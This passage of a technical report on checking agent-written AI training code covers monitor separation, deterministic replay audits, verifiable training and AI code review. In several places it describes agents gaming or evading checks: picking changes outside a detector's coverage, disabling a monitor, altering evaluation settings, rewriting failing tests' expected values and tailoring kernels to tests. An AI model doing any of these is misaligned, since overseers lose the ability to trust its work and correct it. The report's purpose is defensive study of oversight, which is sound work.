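Studies of hardware errors are a poor guide to faults in code because the errors from a code fault can accumulate. Hardware errors are mostly scattered, and most of those that Ma and colleagues measured did little harm to training.

Detection rates for accidental faults also don't carry over to an agent's deliberate changes. Zheng and colleagues' system caught 91% of injected faults, and it should catch a similar share of real faults of the same kind, because the way a worn circuit fails doesn't depend on what the detector covers. But an agent that knows what the detector covers might choose a change outside that coverage, and the 91% rate can't be used to estimate how often the system would catch such changes.

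An agent can also disable a monitor by accident. TrainCheck does not work with PyTorch's compiler, which speeds up programs by replacing parts of their code. An agent asked to speed up a job might reasonably turn the compiler on. Training would continue, but TrainCheck's alarms would stop, and the dashboard would look better. Agents have also changed measurements deliberately, as OpenAI's agents did with evaluation settings in July 2026.

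The agents that write and run training code should not control the code that checks it. A separate team should own the rules, thresholds and alarms, keep them in a repository the agents can read but not change, and run them under an account the training job cannot use. An agent can propose a change, but a person outside the project should approve it.

Monitoring can't be completely separated from the job, because its sensors have to run inside the job. AEGIS is part of ByteDance's training framework, and TrainCheck inserts its recording code into the program it watches. The outside service can at least confirm that every sensor is still reporting. If 1,000 ranks each make ten checks per step, it should receive 10,000 results. If only 9,990 arrive, one rank may have stopped reporting, and the service should raise an alarm even if all of those passed. Wen and colleagues follow a similar principle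 at Amazon, where a check that can't finish counts as inconclusive and never as a pass.

A long run of "no fault" reports is weak evidence that a sensor works. At the rate ByteDance saw in the second half of its deployment, a job with 10,000 GPUs would average about two incidents a month but, by chance, have none in roughly one month out of eight. The monitoring team can find out whether the sensor works by testing it with a known error, as Amazon does with its tolerances. The team should run this test regularly and after every change to the training code.

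Agents can do much of the checking. In Amazon's system, a second agent reconstructs each of the first agent's findings from the raw records before a person confirms it. After each diagnosis, the first agent also proposes the check that would need the fewest resources to catch the same problem again. If the reviewer accepts the check, it is added to the next version of the system, which also runs it on the stored records of earlier runs.

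## Repeating the computation and comparing results

ByteDance's AEGIS repeats small parts of a calculation on the chip that just performed them. Engineers can also replay whole training steps later, on other machines. They load a saved checkpoint, run the recorded steps again and compare the new weights with the ones the job saved. If correct runs always give exactly the same bits, a difference in the weights means the job did something that its records don't show. Most training software doesn't guarantee identical results, however.

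### Why the same code gives different results

Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 changes nothing, and the order of the additions changes the sum:

$$\begin{aligned}(100{,}000{,}000-100{,}000{,}000)+1&=1\\(100{,}000{,}000+1)-100{,}000{,}000&=0\end{aligned}$$

Repeating a training step usually gives numbers that differ only in the last digit. But each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the differences between two runs with the same code and data gradually grow.

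One cause of differing results is atomic addition, in which many GPU cores each add their result to the same number in memory as soon as it is ready. The order of addition, and therefore the rounding, depends on which core finishes first. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the forward pass of a language model rarely uses atomic addition, although engineers often blame it for all the variation in a model's answers. The main cause there is batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. A server with 500 sums to compute can give each core a whole sum, but a single sum of 1,000 terms finishes faster if four cores add 250 terms each and then combine their totals. Both methods are correct, but they round at different points, so the same prompt can get a different answer depending on how many other people are using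 the server.

To measure this, the company gave a 235-billion-parameter model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different responses. The 1,000 responses all matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical.

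Dividing a model over more chips also changes the order in which numbers are added. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, a 2025 paper, calls this the last obstacle to fully deterministic inference and solves it by always adding numbers in the same tree structure. For example, eight numbers are always added as ((1+2)+(3+4))+((5+6)+(7+8)). One chip can compute the whole tree, two chips can take half each, and four can take a pair each, without changing any of the roundings.

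Results also differ between types of chip. To compute *a* × *b* + *c*, some programs round only at the end, while others also round after the multiplication. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.00880 with one rounding and 0.0100 with two. Chips also differ in how they treat numbers very close to zero, and their random-number generators can produce different sequences from the same seed.

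These differences can affect a model's measured ability. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that batch size and the number and version of GPUs can change a model's answers significantly. Reasoning models are especially sensitive, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

### What bitwise determinism costs

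Thinking Machines Lab's first batch-invariant kernels increased the time for a job of 1,000 requests to an 8-billion-parameter model from 26 seconds with standard software to 55 seconds. The company then reduced it to 42 seconds by improving the attention kernel. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced that SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, had adopted the approach.

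The slowdown from making results repeatable has since shrunk. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, point out that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and that the variation comes from the software that chooses between them. Before each operation, this software picks a kernel and its settings based on the batch size. Detent finds the smallest set of values in that choice that must stay constant, then tunes them for the expected traffic. On models of 30 and 70 billion parameters, each output token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times as long for the deterministic modes built into existing software.

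Xin and colleagues also found that reading the source code doesn't show which settings change the bits of the result. For one attention kernel, switching between two block widths changed 31 of 32 output probabilities. For another kind of kernel, all 18 configurations gave identical results. An agent that tunes kernels could therefore change a model's arithmetic without knowing it, and a reviewer could unknowingly approve the change. Running both versions on the same input would show the difference.

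Training needs a deterministic backward pass too, and attention is the expensive part. In the FlashAttention-3 kernel, many cores contribute to the same gradient. The deterministic mode makes them add their contributions in a fixed order, so some cores wait for others. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, measured a loss of up to 37.9% in the speed of this operation. They reduced the waiting by changing the order of the work. With four cores and four blocks of data, the cores start on different blocks and move round in a circle:

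| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core 1 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
| Core 2 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 1 |
| Core 3 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 1 | Block 2 |
| Core 4 | Block 4 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |

No two cores need to add to the same block at once, and the order of additions to each block is always the same. This kind of scheduling made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times faster. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, say the other operations in a language model can be made deterministic with little overhead. They describe deterministic training as an increasingly standard practice in industry.

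The largest published example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic, batch-invariant kernels that give matching bits in pretraining, post-training and inference, with "minimal performance overhead". Each core writes to its own area of memory, and the program then adds up those areas in a fixed order. Previously, cores added to a shared gradient in any order. DeepSeek uses determinism mainly for debugging. If the loss spikes, engineers can rerun the same steps, and the spike should recur. If it doesn't, they can immediately suspect a faulty chip, instead of spending weeks looking for a software bug as some of ByteDance's engineers did.

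Matching bits across different types of hardware takes far more work. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens so that anyone can replay any of its 80,957 steps on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple GPU or an ordinary processor. Their software fixes the order of every sum and rounds in the same places on every machine. It computes each random number directly from the seed and a position, so the number doesn't depend on how a chip divides the work. The order of the training data doesn't depend on the number of ranks either, which avoids the restart fault that the 801 team found.

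This software ran 5.2 times slower than standard PyTorch on six machines with eight GPUs each, and 6.8 times slower on one machine. Hashing the full training state added about six seconds to each step, bringing a typical step to 28 seconds. The run stopped and restarted several times for engineering reasons. Each time, the team went back to the latest checkpoint and compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the original hashes. A job that had lost its optimizer averages or its place in the data would have failed this comparison immediately.

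### Exact agreement in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually runs on two programs. A fast sampler generates the model's attempts, then a trainer computes each token's probability and updates the weights. The two programs should give identical probabilities, but they use different kernels, so their results can differ. Xin and colleagues found that with standard software, the trainer's result matched the sampler's bit for bit on only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens.

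Small differences can add up over a long answer. If the trainer's probability is 0.1% higher than the sampler's for each of 1,000 tokens, its probability for the whole answer is higher by a factor of

$$1.001^{1000}\approx 2.7$$

The trainer then updates the model as though a somewhat different model had written the answer. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through training when the researchers ignored this mismatch, but not when they corrected for it mathematically or made the sampler and trainer agree exactly. Xin and colleagues also saw a standard run collapse and a bit-exact one stay stable. Exact agreement increased the time to write each token by 3% and the time for a whole training step by up to 18%.

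Exact agreement also gives engineers a sensitive test. Suppose a bug leaves the sampler with the weights from the previous step. Its probabilities will be only slightly off, which in ordinary software looks like rounding error. In a bit-exact system whose sampler is meant to have the current weights, a single differing token shows that something is wrong.

The same method can check text that a model wrote for a successor's training data. If the developer recorded the model, prompt, random seed and computing setup, another machine with the same setup can generate the text again, and an example that someone edited afterwards won't match. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical bits whenever the GPU type, software, number format and division of work across chips were the same, although changing the batch size could still change the result.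 A match would show that the recorded model wrote the text, but the text could still pass traits to the successor through subliminal learning.

### Statistical and exact comparison

Without determinism, engineers have to compare averages over many runs. Suppose they suspect that a new version of the training code costs a model 0.2 points on a benchmark, and that training the same model again with another random seed typically moves its score by 0.5 points (the standard deviation, σ). They want an 80% chance of detecting the loss, δ, and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of runs they need with each version is

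$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\times 0.5^2\times 2.8^2}{0.2^2}\approx 98$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% chance of detecting the loss. The engineers would have to train the model 196 times in all. If they trained it once with each version, they would detect the loss about 6% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. Detecting a loss of a whole point would take only four runs with each version, so the statistical method works for large faults but requires too many runs to be practical for small ones.

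If training is deterministic, engineers can run a single step with each version of the code, starting from the same checkpoint and using the same batch, and compare hashes of the resulting weights. The comparison takes two training steps, and its ability to detect a fault doesn't depend on how much harm the fault would eventually do.

A mismatch doesn't show whether the change matters. A harmless change in the order of additions can alter many of the weights slightly, and so can a serious bug. Determinism doesn't remove the 0.5 points of noise from the final scores either. Once two runs differ in a single bit, they drift apart much as they would with different seeds, as the experiments on faulty hardware showed. To learn whether a known difference lowers the score by 0.2 points, engineers would still need about 98 runs with each version. Usually they don't need this measurement, because they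 can trace the mismatch to its cause and judge whether anyone intended the change.

### How many steps to replay

Replaying a whole run doubles its cost, so developers would normally replay a random sample. If *m* of the *N* steps in a run don't match the record, and someone replays *k* steps chosen at random, the probability of catching at least one has the same form as for spot checks of documents:

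$$1-\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)^{k}$$

If 100 steps of a 100,000-step training run were altered, replaying 1,000 steps chosen at random has about a 63% chance of catching at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% requires replaying about 3,000 steps. If only one step was altered, replaying 1,000 steps has a 1% chance of finding it, and good odds require replaying most of the run.

Ordinary mistakes tend to affect many steps, which makes them easier to catch by replaying a random sample. If a job used unmerged code for 10,000 of its 100,000 steps, replaying 44 random steps would have a 99% chance of revealing this. Brief changes are harder to catch, partly because a later step that starts from the altered weights and follows the recorded code correctly will match its own record. The replay therefore has to include an altered step.

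The formula also leaves out the computation needed to reach a step. A replay has to start from a checkpoint, and if checkpoints are saved every 100 steps, reaching a random step takes about 50 steps on average. Replaying 1,000 random steps separately would then take about 50,000 steps of work, half of the original 100,000-step run. Saving a checkpoint every five steps would avoid this, but for a model with 70 billion weights, the checkpoints would fill about 17 petabytes.

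Developers can store fewer checkpoints by replaying ten whole intervals of 100 steps and comparing the weights at the end of each. This also takes 1,000 steps. If the 100 altered steps are scattered at random through the run, the chance of catching at least one is still 63%, but it drops to 1% if they all fall in one interval. Developers who use this method should therefore keep their checkpoints as close together as storage allows.

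*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) presents a complete system of this kind for a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model. The provider records a hash of the full training state at every step and saves regular checkpoints. After training ends and the provider has sealed the records so that it can't change them, a random draw decides which steps the auditor will replay. This order also matters when a developer checks its own agents, because an agent that operates a job shouldn't know in advance which steps someone will check.

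To test the system, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and planted three faults: a false loss report at step 19, a false report of the size of an update at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. Ten steps were chosen at random for the audit. The auditor accepted the first seven and rejected step 35, where the provider had reported an update of size zero and the replay gave 0.085. By then it had repeated 34 steps, which took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Separate checks of steps 19 and 51 caught the other two faults.

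ReplayAudit tries to save work by checking unusual steps more often. It ranks steps by changes in the loss and by the size of the updates, and takes most of its sample from the top 15%. When five of 100 steps used four times the proper learning rate, the auditor needed 12 samples for a 90% chance of selecting one of them, compared with 37 under purely random sampling, and the median audit took 49% less time. Skipped updates did not stand out in the ranking, so the auditor needed 46 samples instead of 37, and the audit took 38% longer than with purely random sampling. The researchers also chose these sample sizes with knowledge of where the faults were, which a real auditor wouldn't have. Purely random sampling is the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know what kind of fault to expect.

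### What a matching replay leaves open

Engineers can replay a job to check whether it ran the recorded code on the recorded data. A replay won't expose a repeatable bug in that code, and neither will AEGIS's checks. To check whether the code is correct, engineers need to compare its results with those of an independent implementation or an earlier version they trust. None of these comparisons can show whether correct code has a desirable effect.

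| Fault | Replay of the recorded code | Comparison with an independent or earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| The job ran unmerged code that changes the weights | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| A chip returned a wrong result | Mismatch, if a healthy chip does the replay | Mismatch |
| A merged kernel has the wrong formula | Match | Mismatch |
| The approved data mixture has too few refusal examples | Match | Match |

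OPEN-1B's developers found a bug that replaying the training run could not have revealed. During an earlier attempt to train the model, the gradient norm began to rise slowly after about 116 billion tokens. They traced this to the backward pass of their attention kernel, which returned zero for every gradient of the queries. Another set of weights had grown steadily to compensate. A replay would have reproduced the zeros exactly, but comparing the kernel's gradients with those of a reference implementation would have exposed them before training started.

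Comparison with an earlier version is especially useful when an agent submits a change that should not affect the results, such as faster data loading or a tidier configuration file. Engineers can run ten steps from the same checkpoint with the old and the new code, and every bit will match if the agent's description is right. A faster kernel is harder to check, because a different order of additions may be what makes it faster. DeepSeek's engineers write kernels in a language that lets them fix the order of additions, so they can make a new kernel match an older, hand-written one bit for bit and check it exactly. Otherwise, engineers have to accept differences within a set tolerance.

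Comparing against an earlier version of the code reveals only faults introduced since that version. If a wrong divisor has been in the code for two years, last month's version has it too. An independent implementation avoids this problem, but its results will rarely match bit for bit because its developers will have made different choices about rounding and the order of operations. When Donaghy and colleagues trained the same design with standard PyTorch on the same data in the same order, the loss ended up about 0.2 lower. They attribute the gap to their use of 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which is plausible, but a modest bug could also go unnoticed in a gap of that size.

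Neither comparison can determine whether an effect is desirable, which is a matter of judgment. Anthropic's imbalance between safety datasets, which taught Claude to refuse too many requests, would have passed both comparisons because the code followed its configuration exactly. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude from their scope harmful data that the customer and provider have both committed to. To catch such faults, developers need to evaluate the finished model and have people examine what went into it.

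### Verification by an outside party

A customer, regulator or rival laboratory might want proof that a company trained a model as it claims. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposes that the company keep a log of intermediate checkpoints, the data used between them and the training settings. A verifier then repeats some of the updates, prioritizing the largest, and measures how far the resulting weights are from the logged ones. Rounding differences prevent an exact match, so the verifier has to accept any result within a certain distance.

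That tolerance turned out to be the weak point. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that a single distance summarizes a huge number of weights, so more than one checkpoint can fall below the threshold. In 2022 and 2023, several research groups showed that someone could forge a log that passed the check without doing the training it described. A tolerance is much less risky when a developer is checking its own code for accidental errors, because they aren't designed to fall within the tolerance.

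Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for evidence that would be harder to forge. They have the company commit to its random seed before training, so that it can't choose a convenient order for the data afterwards. They also use the fact that a model temporarily fits recent training text unusually well. If a document is logged as part of the latest stretch of training, the model's loss on it should be lower than on comparable text it hasn't seen recently. In their experiments, these checks caught all the attacks then known against proof-of-learning. But the evidence is statistical, and Donaghy and colleagues argue that such methods could miss a backdoor that needs only a few documents.

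*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the need for a tolerance when comparing results. The method is "optimistic" because nobody checks the training unless a customer becomes suspicious and asks an auditor to repeat it. The trainer computes in 64-bit precision and rounds each intermediate result to 32 bits, which normally erases the differences between GPUs. Occasionally, though, a result falls so close to halfway between two 32-bit numbers that two GPUs round it differently, just as 2.4999 and 2.5001 round to 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

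With this method, the weights matched exactly across three types of NVIDIA GPU, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the audit 1.3 to 1.7 times. The auditor had to correct at most about 25 roundings per step, although the trainer had logged millions. If the final results differ, the two sides find the first disagreement by comparing hashes halfway through the run, then halfway through the half that contains it, and so on. For 100,000 steps this takes 17 comparisons, after which a judge has to repeat only one small part of the training.

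*Verde* (2025) has several trainers run the same job and a referee settle any disagreement. It needs at least one honest trainer, and the trainers shouldn't share a data centre, because they could then share a fault. Similarly, if copies of one agent wrote both the training code and the replay code inside a company, the same mistake could appear in both.

The recent systems differ widely in size, in cost and in how much the hardware may vary:

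| Work | Largest model tested | Cost compared with standard software | Where the bits match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million parameters, fine-tuning | 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time | Three types of NVIDIA GPU |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion, trained from scratch | 5.2 to 6.8 times slower | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs and ordinary processors |
| Xia and colleagues | 14 billion, fine-tuning | 13% to 50% more time for a 7-billion-parameter model | The same type of GPU and software |
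| Xin and colleagues | 70 billion, writing text for users or reinforcement learning | 4% to 17% more time per token when serving users | The same deployment, with any batch |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | 1.6 trillion, full training | "Minimal" | DeepSeek's own training and inference software |

A developer that controls its own machines can make training deterministic with moderate overhead, even for very large models. In ReplayAudit, almost all the extra time came from deterministic kernels, and recording the hashes added less than 1%. OPEN-1B has high overhead because it lets outsiders check the work on whatever computer they own. Replaying the entire run at its original speed on one of the GPUs it used would still take about three and a half years, so the developers propose that many volunteers each certify a few steps.

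Outside checks also require the company to show its weights and data to the auditor. OPEN-1B's developers published theirs, but a company with a valuable model would not. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that training was correct without revealing either, but they can be slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needed 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images. Their own method took about six seconds for the same step. Xia and colleagues report that newer systems produce proofs for fine-tuning language models. Until proofs become practical for full training runs, developers will mostly replay the training of the largest models themselves, or with an auditor they trust to work inside the company.

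## Code review and testing before a change is merged

Running the old and new code from the same checkpoint shows whether a change alters the weights, but somebody still has to judge whether it should. Developers normally make that judgment when they review the pull request, before the new code is used in a large training run.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up an optimizer. Many optimizers apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step so that none grows too large. Developers usually exempt the normalization weights, so the program keeps two lists of weights and updates them separately. The agent merges the lists so the GPU runs fewer kernels. The new code is shorter, faster and well documented, and every line is valid, but it now applies weight decay to the normalization weights.

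If λ is the strength of the decay, each step multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ in addition to the usual update. A normalization weight that starts at 1 and receives no gradient therefore shrinks after *T* steps to

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^T\approx e^{-\eta\lambda T}$$

With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the weight falls by 0.03% in 10 steps, 3% in 1,000 steps and 26% in 10,000. In a real run, gradients would push many of these weights back up, so nobody could tell from the code alone how much worse the model would be.

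### From description to rollback

When an agent writes in a pull request that its change speeds up the optimizer and leaves the results the same, a reviewer can test that claim, unlike a description such as "clean up the optimizer."

Automated tests come next and catch code that crashes, returns an array of the wrong shape or breaks another program. The weight-decay change would pass them unless someone had written a test for the rule it breaks. Such a test could build the optimizer for a tiny model, list the decay setting of every weight and compare the list with an approved one. The approved list needs a separate owner, because an agent whose test fails may update the expected values. Similarly, an agent that can read a kernel's tests may tailor the kernel to them.

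A short training run also helps if engineers check that the weights exactly match the old version's. With deterministic software, the weights would differ after a single step, which contradicts the agent's description. A ten-step test with a tolerance of 0.1% would pass, because the normalization weights would have moved by only 0.03%. The loss curve would probably look normal in both tests.

An AI reviewer can read the surrounding code, work out which weights now get weight decay, and run small experiments. A human reviewer can do this too, but is most useful for deciding whether the team wants the change. Some developers might reasonably accept decay on normalization weights in return for the extra speed, as long as they know the change has this effect.

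After the merge, operators can try the new code in a small run, then a longer one, and only then in the large run, with a setting that switches back to the old code. This serves the same purpose as releasing a website change to a few users and watching for complaints, which isn't possible for training code because it has no users. The weight-decay fault grows with the number of steps, so the small run would need to track the normalization weights themselves. Switching back does not repair the weights, so operators should save a permanent checkpoint just before the first step that uses new code.

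### Review at Anthropic and other companies

Anthropic described three checks in its April 2026 risk update. People reviewed code before it entered the company's shared codebases. A Claude model looked for common errors, obvious security holes and mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its actual effect. The weight-decay change contains a mismatch of this kind. Automatic tests checked security invariants, for example that two machines that should not exchange network traffic cannot do so. The reviewing model was based on Opus 4.6, so it was less capable than Mythos Preview, which was already writing code at the company.

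Human review covered the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some research code. Researchers merge their code into the main codebase less consistently, so the Claude reviewer also checks less of it. This is a gap for training infrastructure because research experiments determine which settings and methods are used in the large training run.

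The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% before the company introduced its current AI reviewer to 54% by March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). The reviewer uses several agents that look for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings and rank them by severity. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The reviewer once flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's login system, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it. These figures show that the reviewer finds real problems, but they don't measure how many it misses.

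The reviewer described in March could not approve a pull request, but by autumn some changes to Claude Code needed no human approval. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. Claude runs the tests and has a second agent review each change before opening a pull request. More agents then look for bugs and security problems, and unresolved findings block the merge. A classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change based on its risk, though changes to some files always need a person's approval. Merged changes go to Anthropic's employees first and then gradually to the public.

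From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by 20%. Reverts also reflect only the faults that somebody noticed. Users of a coding tool soon notice a broken feature, but a wrong decay setting in training code might never lead to a revert, so the same statistic would be much less reassuring there. Claude Code has its own repository, and Osmani and colleagues do not claim that the rest of Anthropic works this way.

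In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, describes practices across the company. He writes that some entire codebases still require strict human approval. People also check a sample of the automatic approvals, weighted towards risky changes. New AI reviewers start in "shadow mode", where a person must confirm their comments, and the security team tests them by trying to insert malicious changes. Anthropic estimates that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

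OpenAI automatically reviews every internal pull request, and has found that its reviewer works better when it can access the whole repository and run code. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports that engineers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. OpenAI tuned the reviewer to raise few false alarms, so it misses more bugs. *RADAR at Meta* (2026) reports that a system that picks out low-risk changes had merged more than 331,000 of them, with one-fiftieth as many production incidents per change as human-reviewed code. That difference is mostly because people review the harder changes.

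### How often reviewers find defects

Human reviewers miss many defects. In 2013, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 90 changes that coding agents had made to Django, a popular web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. After applying stricter tests and rechecking every label, the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude 5.5 models then reviewed each change at three levels of effort and were allowed to write and run their own tests.

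*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) revisits 174 pull requests that introduced known defects into open-source Python projects. Developers had merged all of them, so any reviewers had missed the defects. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), an OpenAI model repeatedly reviewed 260 short functions written by a Claude model. All had passed the tests that the Claude model could see, but 110 failed hidden tests.

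| Reviewer | Defective changes caught | Correct changes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues: Opus 5.5, high effort | 55% | 6% |
| Shen and colleagues: Haiku 5.5, low effort | 22% | 6% |
| Pereira and colleagues: best agents | About 33% | Not measured |
| Dong: one model, eight readings | 30% | 16% |
| Dong: three model families, 20 readings in all | 48% | 36% |

These reviewers worked on changes that had already passed some tests or an earlier review, so the remaining defects were harder to find than average. Pereira and colleagues' best agents, which ran on the now old GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found nearly half of the most severe defects. The researchers still advise teams to use such agents to assist human reviewers, not to decide what to merge. A commercial tool in the same test made useful comments 78% of the time but found only 8% of the known defects, so a team that judges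 a reviewer by how sensible its comments sound could badly overrate it.

Some apparent misses were not really mistakes. For 32 of Shen and colleagues' 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked. Dong found 57 defective functions that none of the first three model families flagged, and 44 of them failed on a point that the written specification had left open. An AI reviewer can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote down, and the exemption for normalization weights is often unwritten.

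A reviewer's accuracy also depends on how the task is described to it. Dong's reviewer wrongly flagged 68.7% of correct scientific programs when it saw the whole research problem first, and 36.0% when the instructions named the one step that the code had to perform. With the narrower instructions it also caught fewer real defects, 72.8% instead of 87.7%, but the false alarms fell much further. Adding one sentence that told the reviewer to look for what the visible tests did not cover raised the number of defective functions it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56.

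Opus accepted fewer of the 55 wrong changes at high effort (25) than at low effort (37). In every review where a model skipped its reasoning, it accepted the change. A review system could therefore refuse to count approvals made without any reasoning or test run.

Fixed checks and AI reviewers often catch different errors. When Dong planted faults in 140 sets of scientific data, a program that compared the data with its documentation flagged 92, an AI reviewer flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. In another test, a fixed check that traced every number in a report to its source caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their sources, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in both the report and its source. The AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25. These results are a good reason to use both a manifest check and an AI reviewer that judges whether the numbers make sense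 in a data pipeline.

### When a model reviews its own family's code

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that Anthropic uses Claude to review code written by Claude, and that OpenAI uses the same Codex model to generate and review code. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the blogger paddo (2026) objects that five copies of one model share its blind spots, so their votes are not independent. Paddo's logs contain 51 reviews in which another company's model examined a change that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of them found a serious bug. Paddo admits that these numbers are rough. The 29 reviews covered only about ten changes, some of the bugs may have been introduced after Claude's review, and about a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong.

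An AI reviewer might review its own family's work more leniently for a few reasons. One is that models may prefer their own code. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to their own families, though not specifically for code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found a statistically significant but negligible bias in GPT-4 when it judged code. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that Claude Haiku favoured its own solutions over DeepSeek's, but the preference was no longer significant once all the code had the same style. This kind of favouritism seems to be a small problem.

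A larger effect appears when a model judges code in the same conversation in which it wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to fix bugs and then rate the fixes. Models rated a working fix above a faulty one 99% of the time when they saw the fix in a new conversation, but only 89% of the time when they gave the rating in the same response as the fix. In one experiment, models became five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in the repository. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference by itself, and longer reasoning also made little difference. A simple remedy is to start the review in a new conversation, as the Claude Code team does.

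Shared blind spots are harder to remove. When Shen and colleagues had Opus repeat 20 reviews, it reached the same verdict every time, so asking it again would have added nothing. Clinton argues that Anthropic's review agents avoid common blind spots because each has a narrow task. Dong's result with the added sentence suggests that different instructions help, but they can't supply knowledge that the underlying model lacks.

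The published evidence also cannot show how much a second company's model would add. Dong compared the OpenAI reviewer with a stronger Claude model, and the result depended on what counted as an alarm. When only findings graded as serious enough to block a merge counted, the Claude model caught about 4% of the defective functions from its own model family and the OpenAI model caught 30%. When every finding counted, the Claude model caught 59% and the OpenAI model 35%, though the Claude model also flagged more correct code. The two models also ran with different sampling settings. Using a reviewer from a different family is a sensible precaution, particularly if it has to prove what it finds. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes more than 80 agents that unanimously confirmed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single test on running code showed that the flaw did not exist.

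### Rare tampering and common mistakes

Even an accurate reviewer struggles to find something rare. Suppose that one change in 10,000 contains tampering, and that a reviewer flags 80% of tampered changes and 1% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 changes it will flag about 100 harmless ones for each 0.8 tampered changes it catches. The probability that a flagged change really contains tampering is

$$\frac{0.0001\times 0.8}{0.0001\times 0.8+0.9999\times 0.01}\approx 0.8\%$$

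Anthropic's main codebase took in more than 30,000 changes a day in September 2026, up from 2,500 in May, according to Osmani and colleagues. At that volume, a reviewer that wrongly flagged 1% of changes would raise about 300 false alarms a day. Investigating them at 15 minutes each would take about nine people a full working day. Nobody knows how common tampering is, and it may be very rare. If one change in a million were tampered with, the reviewer would raise 12,500 false alarms for each tampered change it caught, and people who investigate thousands of false alarms in a row tend to stop looking closely.

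The same calculation gives much better results for ordinary mistakes. If a sixth of incoming changes are wrong, as in the benchmark data that Shen and colleagues used, Opus at high effort would correctly reject about 910 of every 10,000 changes and wrongly reject about 480, so about two in three rejections would be right. This also helps explain Anthropic's 1% figure. Engineers agree with nearly all of the findings because most concern ordinary bugs, which are common. Their agreement doesn't show how well the reviewer would do on tampering.

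For half of the tampering alarms in the first example to be correct, the reviewer's false-alarm rate would have to be 0.008%, or one in 12,500 harmless changes. If a second reviewer with the same accuracy had to confirm each alarm, and the two erred independently, false alarms would fall from 100 to one and expected catches from 0.8 to 0.64. If the second reviewer instead confirmed half of the first reviewer's false alarms, 50 would remain.

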